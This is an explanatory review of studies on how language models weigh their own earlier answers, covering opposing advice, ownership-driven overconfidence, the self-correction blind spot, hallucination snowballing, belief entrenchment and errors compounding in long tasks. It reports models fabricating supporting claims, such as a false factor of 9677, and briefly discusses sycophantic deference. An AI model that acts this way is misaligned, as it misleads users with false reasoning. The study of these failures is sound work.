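Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is 80% confident in its own, and the adviser is right 70% of the time. If they disagree, either the model is right and the adviser wrong (probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) or the adviser is right and the model wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The chance that the model is right is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The model should therefore keep its answer but lower its confidence from 80% to about 63%. On questions with two options, it should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

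When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under the formula. At that rate, the confidence of the model in the example would drop from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. The larger Gemma model overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 3.4, and GPT-4o by a factor of 2.4.

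Kumaran and colleagues also worked out how confident Gemma had to be before it would keep a hidden answer against opposing advice at least half the time. By Bayes' rule, this threshold should equal the adviser's accuracy.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence at which the model should start keeping its answer | Confidence at which Gemma did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
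| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is right half of the time on a two-option question, as in the top row, contains no information, and the prompt said that 50% was random chance. Gemma still usually deferred to the advice when 75% confident in its own answer.

Gemma still overreacted to opposing advice when its first answer was visible. After subtracting the boost that came from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues estimated that the advice moved Gemma twice as far as it should have. Gemma was therefore both too attached to its answer and too easily talked out of it, and the two errors partly cancelled. Hiding a model's earlier answers would remove the first error but leave nothing to offset the second. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. For the larger Gemma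 model, the figures were 34 points too low and less than one point too high. Someone who tested the larger model only in ordinary conversations, where its earlier answers are always visible, could have concluded that it weighed opposing advice almost perfectly.

The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may have taught the models to defer. They doubt that sycophancy explains everything, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, and these models barely did. In any case, the advice came from a supposed third party, and the user expressed no preference.

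### Three attempts to explain the bias away

Gemma might have been copying the visible letter without looking at the question again. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues had it pick the even number out of two, a task it always got right. They sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it was checking the visible answer against the question. But it kept the obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, averaged over all kinds of advice. Copying could play a larger part in the latitude questions, where the model is often unsure.

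The bias might also arise because the model favors anything in the context over what it learned in training. If so, the bias should disappear when the context also contains the facts needed to answer the question. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes. Gemma again got about three quarters of the questions right, and the bias persisted. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden. (The paper contradicts itself on whether this gap was significantly smaller than the original one.) A general preference for information in the context is therefore an unlikely explanation. But a short answer a few lines up is still easier to use than one entry in a list of 400, so the experiment doesn't rule out a preference for whichever information is easiest to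 use.

The last control tested the effect of ownership by saying in the second message that the original answer had come from a different language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so the bias disappeared. Apparently only the description of the answer's source had changed, since the answer's letter still appeared above the message. A similar change of description made no difference to Xiao and Yu's search agents, but Gemma, unlike those agents, had produced the answer that the main experiment described as its own.

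### Consistency or evidence?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. They compare it with an experiment in which people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. The initial judgement biased the estimates. One explanation is that people commit to the judgement and stop tracking the alternatives, which saves effort and keeps their actions consistent.

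The main rival explanation is that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence about which option is right. The paper partly concedes this when it describes visible answers as "proxies for the underlying evidence that generated them". The control with the other model does not rule this out, because its prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown but said nothing similar about Gemma's own answers. Even a reader with no stake in the answer would give less weight to a source of unknown accuracy, so this wording may be why the bias disappeared, even though the letter shown was the same. Telling Gemma that the other model was right 75% of the time, about as often as Gemma itself, would have settled this.

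If the models were weighing evidence, though, they were doing it badly. Rereading its own answer should give a model no new evidence, because the answer came from the same knowledge the model would use to answer again. Another model's answer might contain something new, so a good reasoner would give it more weight than its own.

The boost was also too large. Gemma's confidence started at around 0.75, and seeing its own answer raised it by 21 points to 0.96, which moved the odds from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1. That increase would be reasonable if an independent source that is right eight times out of nine had agreed with Gemma. Gemma is right about three times out of four, so the boost would be excessive even if its earlier answer counted as an independent opinion. Gemma also readily followed an adviser whose accuracy was no better than chance, so it didn't discount sources sensibly in general. It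 isn't obvious why a model that does this would completely ignore a source of unknown quality.

So the results fit either a habit of self-consistency or a tendency to weigh the first answer badly as evidence. The experiment does establish that it matters whether the model can see its first answer, and that the effect depends on how the prompt describes the answer's source.

The later study *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on answers they had not chosen. The researchers took multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, placed an answer in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this with each of the four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn,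 by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. The effect varied a lot between models. When they had to express their confidence in words such as "high" or "somewhat low", the difference was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46 for Qwen3 30B.

This ownership effect occurs without any prior decision by the model. A preference for particular answers can't be the cause, because the same answers appeared under both labels, and sycophancy would have favoured the answers labelled as the user's. The most likely cause is that models learn in training to trust text in their own turn, although they may also have learned that users who propose an answer are often unsure of it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend relabelling a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is, and they show that this brings confidence closer to accuracy. The improvement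 is less impressive than it sounds, because with three wrong answers for every right one, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will bring it closer to accuracy.

### The self-correction blind spot

The same swap of labels affects whether a model corrects a mistake. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors in either the user's message or the beginning of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the error is answering 3 to the question of what 1 + 1 equals. The model explains that the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message, but often ends its turn without correcting it when the error is in its own reply.

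Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 maths word problems with planted errors of reasoning, and 448 harder problems with errors that a language model had really made. The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of a model's ability to correct that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (rate of right final answers, error in the model's turn) / (rate of right final answers, error in the user's turn).

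A blind spot of 0% means that models correct errors equally well in their own turn and in a user's message, and 100% means that they never recover from errors in their own turn. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, compared with 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for its Claude Sonnet 4. Since the models could correct the same errors in a user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

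The two situations also differ in whether the model has to say more, not only in who seems to have made the error. A model that has just received a message has to reply, and a wrong sum is a natural thing to comment on, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has finished its task and has no particular reason to continue. This difference could explain much of the blind spot. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, which suggests that the model's commitment to the error is not deep. Tsui limits the claim to the error's place in the conversation, because the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's label from that of the position in the transcript.

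Training data explains much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the datasets that developers use to teach models to answer questions. The typical example in the ordinary datasets contained none, so a model trained on them rarely sees a speaker correct their own mistake. In two of the datasets made from the output of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the typical example contained 30 and 170. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%. On the maths word problems, it fell from 97% to 35%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A negative one means that the model recovered slightly more often from errors in its own turn than from errors in the user's.

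Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models after an error in the user's turn and after the same error in the model's own turn. The difference was similar across sets of problems. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's error generally made the models correct more errors in their own turns, while a random shift of the same size had little effect. These models therefore process the same error differently depending on whose turn it appears in. "Wait" hardly changed the activity along the dimension that separates the two patterns, so it must work in some other way.

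Planted errors exaggerate models' blind spot for their own errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models must have been unable to recognise some of the rest wherever they appeared. In this sample, then, attributing the error to the user demonstrably mattered for at most about one uncorrected error in ten. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) draws on the blind-spot finding to propose that a model review its work in a new session, where the work arrives as outside input, but it does not measure whether the blind spot explains why this helps.

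### Facts that undercut an earlier answer

An adviser who names the other option leaves the model little to work out, but in many conversations new information contradicts an earlier answer only by implication. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on puzzles of this type. Each puzzle gives general rules, such as that red objects are usually cubic, about things with made-up names that no model can know from training. The model then receives new facts one at a time, some confirming a rule and others giving an exception. After each fact, it answers yes, no or unknown to whether a particular conclusion follows. An algorithm computes the correct answer at every step.

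Sadhu and colleagues looked at the turns where a model had just answered yes. They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact undercut it. These are some of the results for chains of general rules:

| Model | Next fact supports the conclusion | Next fact undercuts it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 87.1% | 20.3% |
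| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% |

Sadhu and colleagues call the difference confirmation bias. Their result appears to contradict that of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models gave opposing advice too much weight. Both results can be true if models overreact to being told they are wrong but underreact when they have to work that out themselves.

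The DERELAB results don't show that the earlier yes caused the later errors, though. A model that answered yes to everything would get all of the supporting facts right and all of the undercutting ones wrong, even if its earlier answer had no effect. So would a model that didn't understand how exceptions work. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have had to present the same facts without the model's earlier answers, and they didn't. They also didn't attribute those answers to someone else, so the test can't show whether it matters that the answers were the model's own.

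The errors don't clearly show that the models were keeping their original answers, because wrongly switching to "unknown" would also count as an error. GPT-5-mini failed on about 80% of the undercutting facts, but in puzzles where the correct answer had changed by the end, it finished with its original, now wrong answer only 2% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 43% of the time.

Each new fact came with a second question, which asked whether it had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly said "weakened" for 95% of the undercutting facts, even though it mostly got the conclusion wrong. The researchers then reversed the order of the two questions for six other models, but not for a seventh configuration, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning. Gemma 4 31B labelled 97% of the undercutting facts correctly when it gave its conclusion first, but only 26% when it gave the label first.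 Its labels had depended on the answer it had just given, so GPT-5-mini's correct labels may not show that it recognised the evidence and failed to act on it. Reversing the order left the gap between supporting and undercutting facts about the same or larger in all six models.

Extended reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to less than one, although the model also became less accurate on supporting facts. This agrees with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot. But GPT-5-mini reasoned too, and its gap was as large as Qwen3-32B's without reasoning. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, o1-preview, also a reasoning model, changed its answer in 42.6% of trials when the answer was hidden but only 18.1% when it was visible. Extended reasoning evidently helps some models reconsider much more than others.

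## False claims that lead to more false claims within one answer

A model can also commit itself to a false claim within a single reply. If its first sentence is wrong, the rest of the reply may defend that sentence or build on it. Sycophancy is unlikely to explain much of this, because the model has seen only the user's question and no reaction to its answer.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

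Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect *hallucination snowballing* in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it snowballs when it leads the model to make further mistakes it would otherwise avoid. They tested ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, the models had to say whether a number was prime, and every number was. In the second, they had to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, they had to say whether a list of 12 one-way flights connected two cities, and it never did.

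One of the numbers was 9677, which is prime. Confirming this by hand requires dividing it by each of the 25 primes below 100, but GPT-4 began its reply with "No" before writing out any division. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this is too little to settle such questions in one step. The first word is therefore partly a guess. Readers expect to see factors after "No", but a prime number has none besides 1 and itself. GPT-4 wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. In a new conversation, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677.

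Both models opened with yes or no more than 95% of the time. Whenever the answer was wrong, the researchers took the false claim from the explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation:

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 of 500 | 125 (37%) | 374 of 500 | 346 (93%) |
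| Senators | 153 of 500 | 98 (64%) | 435 of 500 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 396 (97%) | 442 of 500 | 417 (94%) |

Zhang and colleagues report averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. (The ChatGPT average uses 68.6% for the senators, although 98 out of 153 is 64%.)

The correct reply to the follow-up question was always no, so a model that tended to answer no would have seemed to recognise its mistakes. That could explain GPT-4's result on prime numbers, where its wrong first answer was also "No", but not the results on senators and flights, where the models first answered yes and then rejected the evidence they had given for that answer.

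Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for most of these false claims. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors a model makes whatever the prompt or settings, and "semantic illusion" for errors on questions the model can answer correctly in an equivalent form. Most of the false factors and flights are closer to semantic illusions, although checking a claim is easier than avoiding it while writing.

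The false factors are a clear case of amplification, since they are new content that supports an earlier false claim. The experiment does not test for an ownership effect, because the model always supplied the first answer itself. If a user had asserted that 9677 was not prime and asked for its factors, the model might also have answered 13 × 745.

Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question, so that the models usually reasoned before they answered. ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60% to 9%, and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. Neither model got any senator questions wrong. Much of the original error therefore came from having to answer before reasoning, rather than from a lack of knowledge. But reasoning first helped mostly by preventing the initial mistake. In 55 of the 58 answers that GPT-4 still got wrong, it again made a supporting claim that it could identify as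 false when asked separately.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues made the questions harder by combining them, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then got more than half of the questions wrong even when told to reason step by step, and more than 65% of those errors snowballed. The models again stated an answer for each part before working it out. The open-weight model LLaMA-2-70B-chat recognised 94% of the false claims it made on the original questions. Searching through ten candidate replies at once, instead of writing a single reply word by word, did not lower its overall error rate.

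Tsui presents the self-correction blind spot as an explanation of snowballing, since a model that rarely corrects text in its own turn has to continue from its mistakes. But models don't always follow a false step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors partway through models' written reasoning and let the models continue. Some continuations ignored the error and still reached the right answer, some carried it through to a wrong one, and 27% corrected it without prompting. The planted errors were cruder than anything a model would write by itself, which may have made them easier to notice.

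### False claims in longer answers

Yes-or-no questions are an extreme case, because the first word determines which answer the explanation has to support. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in ordinary long answers, where a false claim may have little to do with the claim after it. Open-weight models wrote freely on 401 topics, without extended reasoning. A Claude model split each answer into factual claims, searched the web for each, and labelled each claim supported or unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, since obscure details may not appear online. Chakrabarti did not have people check a sample of the labels.

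The main measure is the relative risk, which is the chance that a claim is false when the previous claim was false, divided by the chance that it is false when the previous claim was true. It would be 1 if false claims were unrelated to each other. Chakrabarti calculated it for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, using only answers that contained both true and false claims. This excludes topics on which a model gets everything wrong.

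| Model size (parameters) | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The larger models made fewer false claims, whether the previous claim was true or false, but their relative risk was higher. After a true claim, the smallest model got the next one wrong 74% of the time and the largest 29%. After a false claim, those rates were 80% and 50%. The relative risk was therefore about 1.1 for the smallest model and 1.7 for the largest.

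Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, which is true only in this relative sense. If each claim depended only on the one before it, a run of false claims would last 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5 claims on average in the smallest model and 1/(1 − 0.50) = 2 in the largest. The relative risk also has a ceiling. When 74% of claims after a true one are false, it cannot exceed 1/0.74 = 1.35. There is no such limit on the ratio of the odds (the number of false claims for each true one) after a false claim to the odds after a true one. That ratio is about 1.4 in the smallest model and 2.3 in the next size up, then barely changes, at 2.3 and 2.4 in the two largest.

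The trend also depends on how the models select each word. On a subset of 32 prompts, Chakrabarti had them always take the most probable word instead of picking partly at random. The relative risk was then 2.14 for the 4-billion-parameter model but only 1.66 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Did the first false claim cause the next?

False claims can cluster without influencing each other, because some subjects are harder than others. Suppose half of a model's answers are on an easy subject, where 20% of its claims are false, and half on a hard one, where 60% are. Within each answer, every claim is independent of the last. The chance of a false claim after a false one is then

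(0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 50%.

After a true one it is

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20 / 0.60 = 33%.

The relative risk is 1.5, even though no claim has affected any other. If every answer had eight claims, excluding answers that are entirely true or entirely false would lower the relative risk only to about 1.26. With a bigger gap between the two subjects, such as 10% and 80% of claims false, it would still be about 1.76 after the exclusion, close to the figure for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same part of a subject, such as a person's childhood, on which the model may be less accurate than on the rest.

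In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one false claim causes another. They altered facts in the opening sentence of biographies by GPT-4o, for example changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue. The changes lowered the accuracy of the opening sentence from 97% to 83% but barely affected what followed. Accuracy went from 92.0% to 91.5% in the next sentence, and from 90.8% to 91.2% across everything after the opening.

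False facts in GPT-4o's unaltered biographies clustered slightly. Zhao and colleagues compared each fact's accuracy with the average for its biography, to remove differences between easy and hard subjects, and then measured how these values correlated within a biography. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart.

Even so, longer biographies were less accurate. About 94.5% of the facts were correct in 100-word biographies, and 90.5% in 500-word ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model running out of facts it had learned well. When they asked for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 on their career, 86.0% of the facts were correct. When each 400-word answer covered both topics equally, 88.3% were. The total length and balance of topics were the same, but each answer needed less material on either topic.

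Running out of facts could also explain why Chakrabarti finds that models become less accurate over the course of an answer. In biographies by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the estimated share of false claims rises from 14% at the start to about 45% at the end. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it rises from 90% to 95%. Chakrabarti compares the relative increases, 230% and 6%, and reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with model size. But the smaller model has almost no room to get worse, because an estimated 90% of its claims are false at the start.

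One weakness of the planted birth dates as a test of commitment is that little else in a biography depends on the exact date. A description of a film career, for example, would read the same whether the person was born in 1942 or 1943. But a model that says 9677 is not prime needs to give factors to support the claim. A false claim probably leads to the most further errors when the model has to support it in the sentences that follow. An experimenter could test this by planting claims that need more or less support in otherwise identical answers.

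### Changing how the model chooses its words

Chakrabarti also tried to break the chain by intervening while the model wrote. The method uses a larger model from the same family as the standard. For each candidate x for the next word, it computes

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x),

where p(x) is the probability the smaller model gives the word and q(x) the probability the larger one gives it. Suppose a biography has reached the year of someone's birth. The smaller model gives 1942 and 1943 a 50% chance each, while the larger model gives them 90% and 10%. Then δ is −0.59 for 1942 and 1.61 for 1943. The average of δ, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, measures how much the two models disagree overall. Its variance measures how unevenly the disagreement falls on the different candidates. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk", because when it is high, a random draw can land on a word that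 the larger model considers very unlikely.

The intervention started wherever the larger model gave a word a much higher probability than the smaller model did. It changed the smaller model's probabilities so that δ varied less but had the same average. Words with extreme values of δ became less likely, whichever model had given them the higher probability. In six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the share fell from 35% to 13%. Chakrabarti could also test increasing the variance of δ in four of the six models, and this did not help.

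Those reductions come from the best of several settings for each model, chosen after the results were in, and four of the models contributed only about 20 answers each. The method is also impractical, since anyone who can run the larger model at every step could use its answers instead.

The intervention is also a weak test of snowballing because it changed the choice of words at 16 to 48 points per answer, which directly affected the later claims. Better choices at those points would reduce false claims even if no false claim ever led to another.

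A second version of the intervention came closer to testing this. Chakrabarti took pairs of consecutive false claims and changed the probabilities only for the words between them. The second claim was no longer false in 21% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and setting, with 15 to 31 cases for each. But every second claim was originally false, so the number of false claims could only fall or stay the same. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 normally follows a false claim with a true one about half the time, so having it write the second claim again without the intervention might have worked just as well as the intervention, which achieved 33% to 39%. The experiment lacked a comparison with a random change of the same size between the claims.

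### Reasoning that strengthens the first opinion

Models can also become more committed to an opinion as they reason, without making any clearly false claim. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this without knowing the right answers. It uses the rule that nobody should be able to predict, from a rational person's starting belief alone, whether new considerations will move that belief up or down. For example, someone who is 60% sure now and expects to be 80% sure after thinking it over should already be 80% sure. In probability theory, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a martingale.

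Let bᵢ be the starting belief on question i, as a probability between 0 and 1, and Δbᵢ the change after reasoning. With b̄ and Δb̄ as the averages over all questions, the *Martingale Score* is

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − Δb̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)².

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions and ends at 0.17, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.83. The top of the fraction is 0.02 and the bottom is 0.2, so M is 0.1. Each belief has moved away from the average by a tenth of its original distance. He and colleagues call a positive score *belief entrenchment*. A model that raised all four beliefs by 0.1 would score zero, although its changes would be just as predictable, so the score detects only one kind of irrationality.

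They tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o assigned a belief to each step. These are the scores without any special instructions:

| Model | Forecasting | Opinions | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
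| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Across three kinds of instruction, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. In an appendix analysis that also includes debates between two copies of a model, paper reviews were the most entrenched subject. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group trained specifically for extended reasoning, was the least entrenched overall. The scores apply to each step of the reasoning, so even small ones can add up. At 0.103 per step, a belief 10 points above the average would be about 16 points above it after five steps.

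This entrenchment resembles amplification, because the model becomes surer of its first opinion without new evidence. But a positive score can also result from good reasoning. If a model starts at 60% on questions where the answer is yes 80% of the time, good reasoning should predictably raise its estimate. He et al. found that higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that good reasoning did not produce most of the changes. They could not show the same for paper reviews, and opinions have no right answers to check against.

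It is also uncertain what the score measures. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own probability as an independent observer after reading each step, so the "belief" partly measures how convincing the reasoning was to another model. An argument for one side tends to become more convincing as it goes on. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids part of this problem by applying the martingale rule to a model's own predictions, given the answers it has already generated.

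Under one set of instructions, the models had to argue only for their existing belief. If the score measures entrenchment, these instructions should have raised it sharply. They roughly doubled the average score for forecasting, but the average over all subjects was 0.082, compared with 0.075 without special instructions. All three negative scores came from paper reviews under these instructions.

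He and colleagues never changed a model's opening step, so a general tendency to reason from a cautious start to a firm conclusion could produce the same scores. An experimenter could replace the opening with one that leans the other way and check whether the model's final belief shifts in that direction. Attributing the new opening to another writer in half of the trials would test whether the model is influenced more by text it treats as its own.

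## How earlier mistakes affect later steps in long tasks

When a model works through a long task, each mistake stays in the context for all later steps. Long tasks therefore help distinguish commitment from imitation. A model committed to a wrong claim should repeat or defend it, but has no reason to make new mistakes about something else. A model that imitates its context might make such unrelated mistakes, because the transcript so far shows a speaker who makes mistakes.

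### A hundred additions

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task so simple that most models get a single step right almost every time. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The user named one word at a time, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the total was 40 and "table" was worth 12, the correct reply was 52. The researchers scored each reply on whether the total had changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one error did not make every later reply count as wrong.

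Qwen3-32B did best of the seven models in the first experiment, but it made at least one mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would take about 69 steps to make a mistake in half of its runs, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. The tested models' accuracy instead fell as the task went on.

The growing length of the context could by itself explain the loss of accuracy. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of the totals wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy after a history without errors must come from length, and any further loss from the errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. They call this effect *self-conditioning*.

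Larger models handled long tasks better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped when it contained errors. The researchers conclude that this effect, self-conditioning, gets worse with size. However, a model that starts near 100% also has more accuracy to lose, so it is safer to conclude only that size doesn't remove the effect.

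Commitment is a poor explanation for these errors. A model that kept a wrong total and added every new number to it correctly would have lost no marks. The models instead made new addition errors, which did not support the earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift toward the personality of someone who makes errors, which is the same as the imitation explanation.

A side result also points to imitation. When the researchers had ordinary models write out their reasoning before each total, planted errors still lowered accuracy. When the researchers then deleted the written reasoning from the earlier turns, the models stopped reasoning altogether, apparently because they copied the form of the bare answers that remained.

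By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models trained for extended reasoning stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards right answers may make the models less likely to continue a text in the most probable way, and the models also start each turn without their earlier reasoning. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. For models without extended reasoning, deleting the earlier history reduced the effect of past errors, but telling them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

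All the planted errors were in the model's own turns, so the experiment can't show whether they had more influence because they appeared to be the model's own. Wrong totals from another speaker might have done the same damage.

### Wrong drafts that a model has already rejected

Extended reasoning protects less when the model has to read the faulty work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They gave each model a problem with one or two wrong draft solutions and asked it to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it and then solve the problem. The drafts were real failed attempts by strong open-weight models on problems that those models solved only some of the time.

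Drafts lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points in most cases. These are results for 21 problems from a 2025 student mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Same, with a warning that it is wrong | Same, without the warning, when the model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
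| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% |

GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on the same problems with one wrong draft, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%.

The last column covers only the attempts in which the model correctly identified the draft as wrong. Those attempts were more likely to be going well already, so the column probably makes recovery look easier than it is. Even after rejecting the draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored more than 20 points below its accuracy without one. The two Nemotron models did better than without a draft, perhaps because seeing one wrong route helped them avoid it. GPT-OSS-20B did recover fully on some other tasks, including the arithmetic puzzle described next.

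Repeatedly warning models that the draft's answer was incorrect helped most of them, but GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning than without it on all four sets of competition problems.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, to see what models took from wrong drafts. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The difference between two attempts is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The models didn't copy the draft's answer, but solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without one. This was true even when the prompt had warned the model or the model itself had rejected the draft. The prompt allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but removing that permission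 made little difference.

This looks like narrative lock-in without ownership. The drafts appeared in the user's message, named no author and often came from a different model, so the model had no earlier decision of its own to defend. The longer prompt and the extra work of checking could explain part of the drop in accuracy, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. Correct drafts usually raised accuracy, and wrong ones still lowered it when the researchers left out the instruction to check.

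The benefit of correct drafts also fits the explanation that models treat an earlier answer as evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it had judged a draft wrong. On one competition, its accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when it had no draft. But the model also became worse at using correct drafts.

The effect can build up when developers have a model improve its own work. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly read and revised its previous answer. Taking the most common answer from several independent attempts improved its accuracy.

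### The user's mistakes and the model's own

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, come closer to measuring ownership, because they put wrong answers in either the user's message or the model's earlier replies. The user in these conversations never points out a mistake and simply asks the question again. Three large models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave these average results:

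| Measure | Claim came from the user | Claim stood in the model's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy in programming | 45% | 36% |
| Loss of accuracy in spatial mathematics | 39% | 37% |
| Switches to the opposite side of a controversial question | 18% | 28% |

On problems with a right answer, mistakes attributed to the model did no more harm than the user's. This was true even in the programming comparison, where the model's replies contained the mistake five times and the user made it once. Sycophancy may add to the user's influence, but it can't explain why a mistake in the model's own turn does almost as much damage.

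The result was the opposite on controversial questions, where a stance against the models' usual view changed their answers more often when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user supported it. With no stance in the context, the models chose their less common answer under 5% of the time. The researchers had written the earlier reply to contradict the model's usual view, so a preference for the claim can't explain its influence.

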